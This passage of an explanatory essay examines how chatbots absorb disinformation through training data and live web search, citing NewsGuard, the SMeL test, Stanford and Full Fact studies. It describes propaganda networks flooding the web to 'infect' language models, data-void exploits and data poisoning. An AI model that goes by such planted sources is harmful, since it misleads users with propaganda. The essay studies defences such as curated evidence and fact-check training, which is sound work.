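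This is good evidence that gaps in coverage matter, but it doesn't rule out the network as a cause. Propagandists can create a gap by inventing a story that no reputable journalist has reason to cover, and then fill it themselves. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reports that the company's co-chief executive, Steven Brill, said at an event that the network publishes about 18,000 articles for each false claim. That many articles could easily add to the effect of a shortage of good sources.

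The study is also better evidence about search than about training. According to Alyukov and colleagues' methodological appendix (2025), the chatbots could search the web and chose when to do so. A citation shows that a chatbot found a page, but not that its developers trained it on that page. In at least 17 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation, the chatbot did not use a Pravda link as support, so it may have relied on other websites, on what it had learned in training, or on the user's wording. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the same prompts with search switched off and preferably examine the training data, as in the experiments on poisoning.

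### False text that arrives through search

A chatbot with web access often writes a search query before it answers. Software then finds pages and adds their text to the prompt, and the model replies using both the question and the pages. A model trained only on true text would therefore still encounter rumours and propaganda when it searched for them.

A model trained without certain falsehoods might even encounter them more often. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) notes that models are especially likely to search when a prompt is about something absent from their training data. A question about microchips in vaccines would be unfamiliar to a model trained without that rumour, and its search would bring up believers' posts along with fact-checks.

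Models don't reliably ignore a bad source when given one. In one part of *The SMeL Test*, researchers gave models two sources on the same subject and told them to ignore the unreliable one. When the sources were *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the forum site Reddit, the Reddit text still influenced between 57% and 68% of the summaries by four models, all from 2025 or earlier. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that AI systems drawing on state media gave less factual answers, particularly when the outlets were aimed at foreign audiences. NPR's test found a similar pattern in Claude, a current product. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded, but the harder stories may simply have had fewer good sources.

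NewsGuard blames live search for the rise in chatbots' false answers between 2024 and 2025. The timing fits, because chatbots were adopting it as their refusals disappeared, but developers also changed the models during that year.

Blocking known propaganda sites would probably help only partly, because an honest news site may quote an official's false statement without comment. Supplying a correction appears to work better. NewsGuard restricted a model's search to reliable publishers and added a rebuttal whenever a prompt matched a false claim in its database. On 30 prompts about Russian claims, this model never repeated the falsehood, while the top chatbots did so 20% of the time. NewsGuard sells the data behind both measures and tested them on false claims that its own analysts track, so an unfamiliar rumour would be a much harder test.

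The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar benefit with material from someone else. Neither reasoning nor ordinary web search improved models' fact-checking much, but giving them relevant summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact raised accuracy by an average of 233%. In both studies, the models did well after reading the false claim together with its refutation. That favours giving a model labelled falsehoods, although it could read them when it answers, without having trained on them.

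Search can also make up for gaps in a model's training. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. He said the chatbot found the debunking and explained it in English. A model trained only on true text could do the same if somebody had written the debunking.

A model trained on filtered text would also need search to stay accurate, because true statements go out of date. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but they sometimes presented old rules or figures as current, and they gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A filter would have had no reason to remove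 the pages those answers came from, because the pages were accurate when written.

Training still matters when a model can search. According to Huo, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that training models on fact-checking articles may greatly improve their answers about false stories. Because fact-checks quote the claims they refute, a crude filter for false claims could easily remove some of the most useful pages from the training data.
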